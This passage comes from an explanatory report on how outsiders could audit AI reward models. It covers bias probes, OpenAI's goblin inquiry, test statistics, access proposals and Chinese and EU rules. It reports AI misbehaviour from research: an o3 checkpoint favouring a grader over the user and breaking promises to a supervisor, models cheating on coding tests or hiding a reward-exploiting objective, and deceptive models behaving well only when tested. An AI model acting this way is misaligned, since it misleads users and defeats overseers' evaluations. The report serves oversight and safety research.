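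The last test tries to remove a bias. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations for long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction in which the model represents length. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias, and a similar correction reduced the penalty for uncertainty, while average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell by less than one point. The method did not work for flattery, because the correction that stopped a model from agreeing with wrong users also made it agree less with users who were right. A reviewer who has the weights can therefore learn whether a bias has a simple fix or would probably require the lab to retrain the model.

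A lab may limit the number of scores it gives outsiders, because someone with unlimited scores could copy the reward model. The word list, *RewardBench 2* and 1,000 matched pairs for each of five features would together take about 32,000 scores, an eighth of the number needed for one exhaustive search of a Gemma model. A reviewer with a limited allowance should start with those three.

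## Tracing a trained habit back to the reward: OpenAI's goblin inquiry

Probes can show what a reward model favors, but proving that a habit in the finished chatbot came from the reward requires examining the training records. OpenAI did this after ChatGPT started putting goblins in its metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the inquiry, which relied on records that only the company holds. The habit was harmless, but a reviewer could follow the same steps to trace a dangerous one.

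### From a word count to a reward signal

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and might not have noticed it without the researcher's suggestion.

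Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. OpenAI found that many were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which could explain part of the difference. But mentions had also been rising from one release to the next, and OpenAI suspected that its training for personalities was responsible.

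OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

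This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% of answers without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

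In mid-March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, the example answers that the model had learned to imitate, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Labs often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. A reward can therefore make a word more common in one model's answers, and the next model can pick it up by imitation.

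OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

| Step | Records OpenAI used | What an outsider could do with ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the rise | Word counts from users' conversations | Send the same prompts to successive versions |
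| Find where it is concentrated | Counts for each personality | Switch personalities and compare |
| Identify the reward | Training answers, grouped by task, with scores from each signal | Nothing |
| Follow the spread | Answers from successive checkpoints, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Compare released versions only |
| Explain the return | The text of the fine-tuning data | Nothing |

### What OpenAI left out

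OpenAI does not say how much higher the creature answers scored. A dataset counts toward the 76.2% however small the average difference was, but the size of the difference strongly affects training. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports how often and by how much a reward model favored answers containing the word "AI". Over 1,000 prompts, the answer with the word scored higher 76.9% of the time, and the average scores were 5.84 with it and 5.23 without. By the idealized formula from the first section, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.61 would multiply the odds of the favored answer by about 450, while a gap of 0.01 would raise them by about 10%.

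As a control in the same test, four outside reward models scored the same answers, and on average they gave the versions with "AI" lower scores. The preference was therefore peculiar to the first reward model, and the answers with the word were probably not just better written. OpenAI could have run the same check on its goblin answers with unrelated reward models.

OpenAI also leaves out the number of datasets. The smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the reward favored neither kind of answer, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 3% of the time. A split of 160 out of 210 would almost never occur by chance. The number of reward signals also matters, because OpenAI picked the one that looked most suspicious. If it had compared 20 such neutral signals over 21 datasets, there would be about a 40% chance that at least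 one would look this uneven. But chance would be unlikely to single out the signal for the personality that produced two thirds of the goblins. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, but an outside reviewer would need the number of datasets and signals to confirm it.

The comparison also can't show whether the reward favored the word itself or the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and this reward was supposed to favor playfulness. The raccoons and pigeons suggest that it favored something broader than two words. A reviewer could ask a language model to remove the goblin from each answer and then score the answer again. *RATE* (2024) rewrites each answer twice, as described earlier for matched pairs, to allow for side effects of the rewriting.

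OpenAI's explanation of the spread is less well supported. If another reward or the reused answers had encouraged goblins everywhere, mentions would also have risen at similar rates with and without the Nerdy prompt. The best test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such run. It also doesn't say whether that reward was still active when GPT-5.5 began training or how many of the fine-tuning examples mentioned goblins, so the new goblin mentions could have come from the reward, the examples or both.

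Outsiders can study this kind of spread on a small scale. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to include a goblin in every answer. The paper collected the model's replies to 10,000 ordinary requests and kept those that included a goblin. Someone could fine-tune a model on these replies with the Nerdy prompt attached, then remove the prompt and count how many replies still mention goblins. This would show whether a habit can spread beyond the prompt it was trained with, but not whether that happened at OpenAI.

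### How many pairs to compare

A reviewer with access to a lab's training answers could repeat OpenAI's comparison with simple statistics. The reviewer would find tasks for which the policy wrote some answers with the feature and some without, pick one of each at random from each task, and check which scored higher. Both answers must come from the same task for their scores to be comparable, and using only one pair per task keeps an unusual task from counting many times.

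If the reward is indifferent to the feature, the answer with the feature should win about half the time. Suppose it wins 232 of 400 pairs, or 58%. Chance would give 200 wins on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$. The result is therefore

$$z = \frac{232 - 200}{10} = 3.2$$

standard errors from chance. An indifferent reward would produce a result this far from even, in either direction, about 14 times in 10,000. The true rate probably lies between 53 and 63%. The reviewer should report the average score difference as well, adjusted for the reward model's scale.

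The reviewer should choose the number of pairs before looking at any scores. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

With only 400 pairs, the test would have little more than a 50% chance of detecting it. A lab could therefore run a small test, find nothing significant and truthfully report that it had found no bias.

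Rare features make this harder. If one answer in 1,000 contains the word and the lab saved eight answers per task, the reviewer would have to search nearly 100,000 tasks to find 780 pairs. A random sample of a few thousand tasks would contain far too few pairs, so the reviewer needs to be able to search everything the lab saved.

### When a reviewer tests many features

OpenAI knew which words to look for, but a reviewer who doesn't might test every common word, along with features such as length and tone. Some of these would appear to affect the reward by chance. If 100 independent features have no effect, testing each at the 5% level will flag five on average.

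The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 features, each result must have a probability below 0.0005 under chance, which means it must be about 3.5 standard errors from the rate expected by chance. The 232 wins out of 400, with a probability of 0.0014, would no longer count as a finding, though they would have if the reviewer had tested 36 features or fewer. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, the reviewer would need about 1,860 pairs for each of the 100 features, compared with 780 for a single test.

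The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It allows some false findings but aims to keep their expected share below a chosen level, such as 5%. The reviewer sorts the 100 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0005, the next with 0.001, the next with 0.0015 and so on. The reviewer finds the last probability below its limit and keeps that feature and all those before it. For example, a probability of 0.0014 would pass in third place, where the limit is 0.0015. This procedure suits a first search whose findings the reviewer will test again. Bonferroni is safer if a single finding could lead to a penalty.

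Either way, the reviewer has to count every test, including the ones that found nothing. Testing 100 features on ten reward signals makes 1,000 tests. The reviewer can correct for fewer tests by searching for suspicious features in half of the tasks and testing only the few strongest on the other half.

Software can suggest what to test. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI that turns a reward model into a readable rubric. A reviewer could test each item in the rubric on training answers. *RewardExplainer* tests features by editing answers, and keeps a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model's choice also conflicts with a human preference.

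When *UNMASK* searched the part of *RewardBench 2* that covers precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. The data may contain no shortcut, or it may contain one that the program could not describe.

### Models that act on what they think a grader wants

A model can learn to mention goblins without any notion of what the reward favors, or it might work out what scores well and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second behavior reward-seeking. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They use "grader" for anything that scores or monitors a model, including a reward model. In one example they selected, a user asked for an odd number, and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model,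 a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, ignored the user and gave an even number.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help the user. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader has other preferences is not a reliable test, since a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning to change the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, about what different people and systems preferred. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the fine-tuned model could not simply imitate one.

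They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python and that users preferred a longer one. The other learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs written in the compact style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader prefers compact}) - R(\text{users prefer compact})$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The design requires the parties' preferences to conflict because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often treated it as shared by the others, so the researchers couldn't tell whose preference the model was following.

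The team tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three questions of coding style and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law). Testing each of the six pairs of parties in both directions on all three questions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later models had merely become better at learning from the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

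The team then switched from coding style to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word most of the time. A test in which models could falsify a regulatory report showed a similar pattern.

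To check the method, the team applied it to models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The method also worked on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. For its version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had taken to cheating less strongly.

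The results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Fine-tuning could also have altered the models in ways the team did not check. The change between checkpoints is stronger evidence than any single gap, because a flaw in the documents would affect early and late checkpoints alike.

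This method needs checkpoints and permission to fine-tune them, but not the reward model. It can't reveal what the real reward favored, since the preferences in the documents were invented, so a reviewer would still need the scored training answers. But if a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, a good result on a test of the finished model is less reassuring. Højmark and colleagues want labs to look for reward-seeking throughout training. (Apollo's later work inside OpenAI appears in a later section.)

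### Errors in the reward code

A lab can describe its reward honestly and still be wrong about what its code does. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. If the reward depends on this text, training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text less useful for detecting misbehavior. In December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought.

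In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, preference models (another name for reward models) also received the reasoning. The error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it plausible.

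Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praises Anthropic for reporting the error but argues that it should have prevented it. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought, so the company may have been more careful elsewhere.

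Anthropic inspects its training tasks before use, looking for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. It found and fixed numerous problems but missed some. It also tested its training monitors on known ways to cheat, and they caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. They did not reliably catch, for example, a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. A reviewer who relies on a lab's logs should ask for the results of tests like these to learn what the logs are likely to miss.

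One of Redwood's two suggested checks for exposed reasoning is to read about 100 random samples of the exact text that the reward code or reward model received. If 8% of samples contain the chain of thought, the chance that none of the 100 would contain it is about 1 in 4,000. For the earlier error, the chance that 100 samples would include a faulty one was less than 1%. Reviewers should therefore take extra samples from the end of training and from each type of task.

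The other check can run automatically on far more samples. The reviewer changes only the chain of thought and submits the episode to the reward code again. If the score moves by more than its normal variation between runs, the reward depends on the reasoning. If an error affects one episode in 10,000, the reviewer would need about 30,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of including an affected one. An unchanged score is weaker evidence because the code may respond only to certain words in the reasoning, so the reviewer also needs to read the code that assembles the reward's input.

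## How much access reviewers need: published proposals and experiments

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward signal because its staff could search the company's own training records, whereas an outside reviewer can search only what a lab hands over. Researchers have published proposals for what labs should hand over since at least 2022. Researchers writing about RLHF mostly wanted labs to describe their reward models. More recent proposals cover AI audits in general and would give auditors much deeper access, but the two most detailed ones do not list the reward model among the things an auditor should see.

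### Documents that describe the reward model

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues listed what labs should disclose about RLHF. They wanted labs to publish most of this information and to share privately with auditors any details that could help others build dangerous systems. Seven items on the list concern the human feedback and the reward model.

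| What the lab would disclose | What it could reveal | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining process and data | Biases the model had before RLHF | Reward models built on Llama and Gemma rank values differently |
| How it chose and trained labelers | Malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified labelers | OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its researchers |
| How it chose the examples to judge, and any protection against planted ones | Unrepresentative or poisoned data | Adding near-duplicate answers can change which answer wins |
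| Type of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings | Feedback that carries too little information | Pairwise choices don't show how much a labeler cares |
| Quality checks and agreement among labelers | Careless or inconsistent labels | Only one person labeled most of OpenAI's comparisons |
| Loss function and treatment of disagreement | A reward model that misrepresents what people want | The standard loss ranks answers by Borda count |
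| Tests of the reward model, including attempts to make it fail | High scores for bad answers | A model trained on Arena votes preferred unsafe answers to refusals |

The other items cover tests of the finished chatbot, past audits, the failures a lab expects and its plans for correcting them.

The list fits the 2022 recipe, which used human labelers and one reward model. It omits the weights that combine several reward signals, as well as rubrics and the models that apply them. If OpenAI had disclosed all seven items before the GPT-4o update, outsiders would have learned that it was training on thumbs-up ratings, but not how heavily it weighted them.

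The lab would also write all of these descriptions itself, so a reviewer would need the underlying records to check them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to save every answer the policy writes in training, with the score from each part of the reward. In the guide's example, the saved answers show that the model was guessing about obscure subjects, which no one could tell from the total reward of 0.42. Saved answers also let people ask new questions about old training runs, as OpenAI did when it searched for "goblin". A lab that followed this advice would have the records a reviewer needs.

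Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposed a standard document for all kinds of reinforcement learning systems, including those used in social media feeds, vehicles and energy infrastructure. A related paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), presents the same idea to computer scientists. Casper, Davies and colleagues summarize the proposal as regularly reporting the reward's components. Regular reports would help because labs change their rewards between releases. If OpenAI had updated such a report with each version of GPT-4o, the April report would have listed the new user-feedback signal.

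Lambert, who worked on the 2022 proposal with Gilbert, later called for access to the reward model itself. His 2023 Interconnects post, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, argued that letting researchers query reward models would also help the companies by giving them new ways to find weaknesses. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues add that testing reward models can show which values they contain. The black-box access Lambert wanted would let a reviewer run most of the probes that researchers have tried on open models.

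*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should publish their reward models. It claims that a model's abilities come mostly from its size, so a company could publish its reward model and still compete. This argument is less convincing now that labs also use rewards to teach reasoning and coding, because a published reward model could help a competitor train those skills.

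### Levels of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied the access that safety researchers use by classifying 66 papers and interviewing 12 researchers. All 19 papers on alignment studied models that the researchers' own organizations had built or that anyone could download, and none relied on an API, the interface through which software sends queries to a company's model. Papers that evaluated models' abilities and safety needed less access, and interviewees thought queries were enough for much of this work.

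Bucknall and Trager describe a case in which queries were not enough to explain a model's behavior. A researcher assumed that a company had trained the model with RLHF and explained its behavior on that basis. After publication, the researcher learned from several credible sources that the company had not used RLHF on that model, so the explanations no longer applied, although the behavior was real.

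Bucknall and Trager recommend a special API that would give trusted researchers access to output probabilities, fine-tuning, older versions of each model, information about training data, and families of related models. They mention reward models only as auxiliary parts of training and don't propose letting researchers query them. The model families could still help a reviewer, who could compare versions from before and after RLHF to see what the training changed, though not which reward signal was responsible.

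Two proposals from January 2026 define levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of whether a model could, for instance, help with a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers a company's safety and security as a whole. In both proposals, each level adds to the one before.

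| Level | Access to models | Information about training | Time and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues, 1 | Queries, including to checkpoints and versions without safety training | Topics included and excluded | At least 20 working days |
| Charnock and colleagues, 2 | Fine-tuning and output probabilities | Nothing more | At least 20 working days |
| Charnock and colleagues, 3 | Activations and gradients | Contents of the datasets and how the company selected them | More than 20 working days |
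| Brundage and colleagues, 1 | Queries to several versions, with output probabilities | The company's own statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2 | Grey-box access | Samples of training logs and parts of the data | Months; $1 million or more |
| Brundage and colleagues, 3 | White-box access to all models | Training data and detailed logs | Several years; several million dollars a year |
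| Brundage and colleagues, 4 | Checks of the hardware the models run on | Logs that show any tampering | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

At the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, evaluators would learn which contractors supplied human data and how the company filtered it, which would fill in part of a provenance file. Evaluators could also test the company's safety classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, separately from the chatbot. A reward model also judges answers, though it does so during training, and a lab could let reviewers test it the same way. Charnock and colleagues probably left reward models out because they were concerned with what a chatbot can do, while a reward model also shapes what the chatbot tends to do.

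The time limits would be a large change. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with so little time can run the tests they already have, but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail. Reviewers would probably need new tests for a reward model that outsiders have never been allowed to query.

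Brundage and colleagues list dozens of things an auditor might see, including training documents and system logs, but the only scoring rubrics they mention are those a company uses in evaluations. Their third level includes white-box access to "all models", which should include the reward model, but in January they thought that level might not be feasible until early 2027. Their near-term goal for the most advanced companies is the second level, where auditors see samples of the training logs. They acknowledge that audits at this level miss problems outside the samples. A rare habit such as the goblins could easily be missed this way, so a reviewer working at the second level should ask for the reward model and a search of all the saved training answers.

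Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. An auditor would make this error by approving a chatbot because its reward model passed every test. The lab may give a sound reward model too little weight, or the chatbot may have a dangerous tool that the reward model never scored. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors do.

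### Whether testing the chatbot is enough

One view is that a regulator should test a chatbot's answers and leave the training to the company, because the answers help or harm users whatever scores they received in training. Google took a similar position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated in their 2024 paper on black-box audits.

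Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give better reasons for stopping at black-box access to the finished system, although they propose it as a minimum. A harmful answer to a reviewer's question is direct evidence of how a chatbot behaves, whereas a flaw in the training data may never affect its behavior. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data. Black-box tests are cheap enough to repeat often, and reviewers can run them before release and on situations that haven't yet arisen. The tests also remain valid when a company changes its training methods. A regulation written around the 2022 training recipe would already fit DeepSeek poorly, since DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model.

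Studies of open reward models also support testing the finished chatbot. A high score on *RewardBench 2* is a poor predictor of the resulting chatbot's quality, and the same reward model can change one policy slightly and another drastically. A reviewer could therefore find a real bias in a reward model that has no noticeable effect on the chatbot. A sycophancy test of the finished GPT-4o would have been enough to stop the April 2025 update.

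Casper and colleagues reply that reviewers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so the result depends on which ones they choose. If a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a reviewer would need about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot would do it about 100 times daily. If the behavior depends on an unusual phrase, random questions may never trigger it. A company that knows the test questions can also change the chatbot's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

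Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently after release. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests. A separate reward model is less likely to change its behavior for a reviewer, because its training gives it no incentive to do so. This argument is weaker for a system like DeepSeek's, in which the policy grades its own answers.

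A fault in the reward model can also matter before it shows up in the chatbot. If the reward model greatly overrates an answer that the chatbot almost never writes, the fault has little effect on training. But the next version of the chatbot may write that answer more often, and the same reward model would then reinforce it. Testing the current chatbot would not reveal this risk.

Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide the evidence needed in court. They suggest deciding how much more access an auditor should have by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the company complies with a rule, and asks what evidence could overturn it.

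Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to agree with mistaken users at most 10% of the time. A reviewer asks 200 questions that each contain a mistake, and the chatbot agrees with the mistake in 30 of them. A chatbot exactly at the limit would do so 30 or more times in less than 2% of such tests, so the reviewer can reject the presumption of compliance without knowing anything about the chatbot's training.

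A bad test result doesn't identify its cause, as was the case with GPT-4o. If the company says its reward model is not to blame, the reviewer would have to read the system prompt and see how the reward model scores answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user.

Cen and Alur's method supports giving reviewers access to the reward model when they are investigating what caused a behavior. A regulator that only sets limits on behavior can often do without this access, but one that orders a company to fix a fault will usually need it.

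This suggests testing the chatbot first and asking for the reward model only if it fails. That would also answer Cen and Alur's objection that examining every system's whole training process is impractical. But a chatbot that recognizes the test may pass when it should fail, and the reviewer would then never ask for the reward model. For the most capable models, a reviewer should examine the reward model even when the chatbot passes.

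### What access can be traded for

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more data or computing power could make up for an auditor having less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors. Some received only a model's outputs, while others also received its output probabilities or the activations of one or more internal layers. They also varied the amount of data each auditor had and the size of its network, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

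The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap can range from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it from those alone.

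Access mattered much more when the developer was dishonest. In this task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the swap. Goyal and colleagues measured how often auditors rated a swapped response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors that saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.5 regardless of their size or the number of queries. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Seeing the layer between them added almost nothing, as did making more than about 100 queries per model.

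The last task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor read a question and a reply and had to decide whether the reply was a lie. The scores are on the same scale and show how far extra data could replace access.

| Example replies the auditor learned from | No internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

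Thirty times as much data almost made up for not having access to a layer. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less to the score, so most of the benefit of internal access came from the first. These are averages, and results varied by model. With only the text of the replies, auditors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, for which more data could fully replace access to the layers. A regulator that tested only Gemma could set an access requirement too low for Mistral's model.

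The high scores also depended on the auditor having seen the same kind of lie before. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, and the auditors of two models did no better than chance. Training on more examples sometimes worsened results on new kinds, possibly because the auditors had learned details specific to the old ones. A real auditor would rarely have labeled examples of the exact deception it was looking for, so its score would probably be closer to 0.67.

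Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access do not seem to substitute for one another. They gave the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, and said it is very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues found that substitution depends on the task, so both can be right. They recommend that regulations specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

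None of the three tasks audits a reward model, but two of them resemble questions a reviewer might ask about one. The first is whether the reward model scores flattering answers higher than candid ones. Like the fairness gap, this is a difference between two averages, so more scores would probably help the reviewer more than the weights would. The second is whether the lab has returned the reward model's real scores. This is a question about manipulation, and the scores alone may not answer it. A reviewer could submit answers from training and compare the results with the scores the lab recorded at the time, but a dishonest lab could fake both sets.

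Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an auditing game involving a model that had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found this hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not.

The deepest access Goyal and colleagues tested was to activations. They left weights, training data, documents and logs for later work, so their results can't show how useful outside-the-box access is.

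## What regulators can already demand: Chinese, European and American rules

None of the main AI laws in China, the European Union or the United States mentions reward models. A regulator who wants to inspect one has to rely on broader terms, such as "labeling rules" in China, "source code" in Europe and "all materials reasonably necessary" in Illinois. Regulators have hardly tested how far these terms reach. The EU's strongest powers took effect only in August 2026, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

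### China: labeling rules on request

Of the Chinese, European and American rules, only China's specifically mention labelers' instructions. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 8 requires companies that label data during development to write "clear, specific, and operable" labeling rules, in the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. They must also train their labelers, assess label quality and check samples for accuracy.

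Article 19, in CYRILLA's translation, requires companies under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labeling rules and their "algorithm mechanism", and to give inspectors the technical and data support they need. An inspector with these powers could have found the mismatch in OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions by asking which rules labelers had followed when producing the training data.

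A company could satisfy the duty to explain with a summary, so that duty is weaker than a duty to hand over documents. An inspector would probably have to invoke the duty to provide support to get the full instructions and a sample of the preference data.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover graders, which DeepSeek and Moonshot now use for many answers. A regulator could argue that a rubric is a labeling rule and the grader is a labeler, but a company could reply that the grader's scores go straight into training and never become labeled data. If the company is right, the law covers less of the reward each time a lab replaces people with graders.

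Article 7 requires companies to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, according to another translation, ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. An inspector could therefore ask which outside model judged a set of answers and on what terms. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek raises the same question. The article does not specify whether breaking a foreign company's terms of service makes a source unlawful.

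China's national standard on data annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and is recommended, not mandatory, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft under the title *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. CSET found no public copy of the final text, so outsiders can't be sure which of the draft's requirements remain in it.

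CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes preventing physical harm and disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A Chinese inspector could object that a lab's labeling rules are too tolerant of dissent. Inspectors with the power to examine a reward model can also influence what it favors, so a country that copied Article 19 would need to limit what they could use that power for.

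A companion standard, GB/T 45654, supports the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the standard includes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a 5% limit on contaminated training data. The questions test the finished chatbot and the limit applies to the training data, so a lab could meet both without showing anyone a reward score.

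If a company breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Those penalties are enough to make a company cooperate, but little is public about what inspectors have asked for under Article 19, and no public record shows whether they have ever examined a reward model's labels.

### Europe: what a model is "designed to optimise for"

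The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind most chatbots, to keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, suppliers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires the documentation to cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Suppliers must also describe the type and origin of their training data and how they filtered it.

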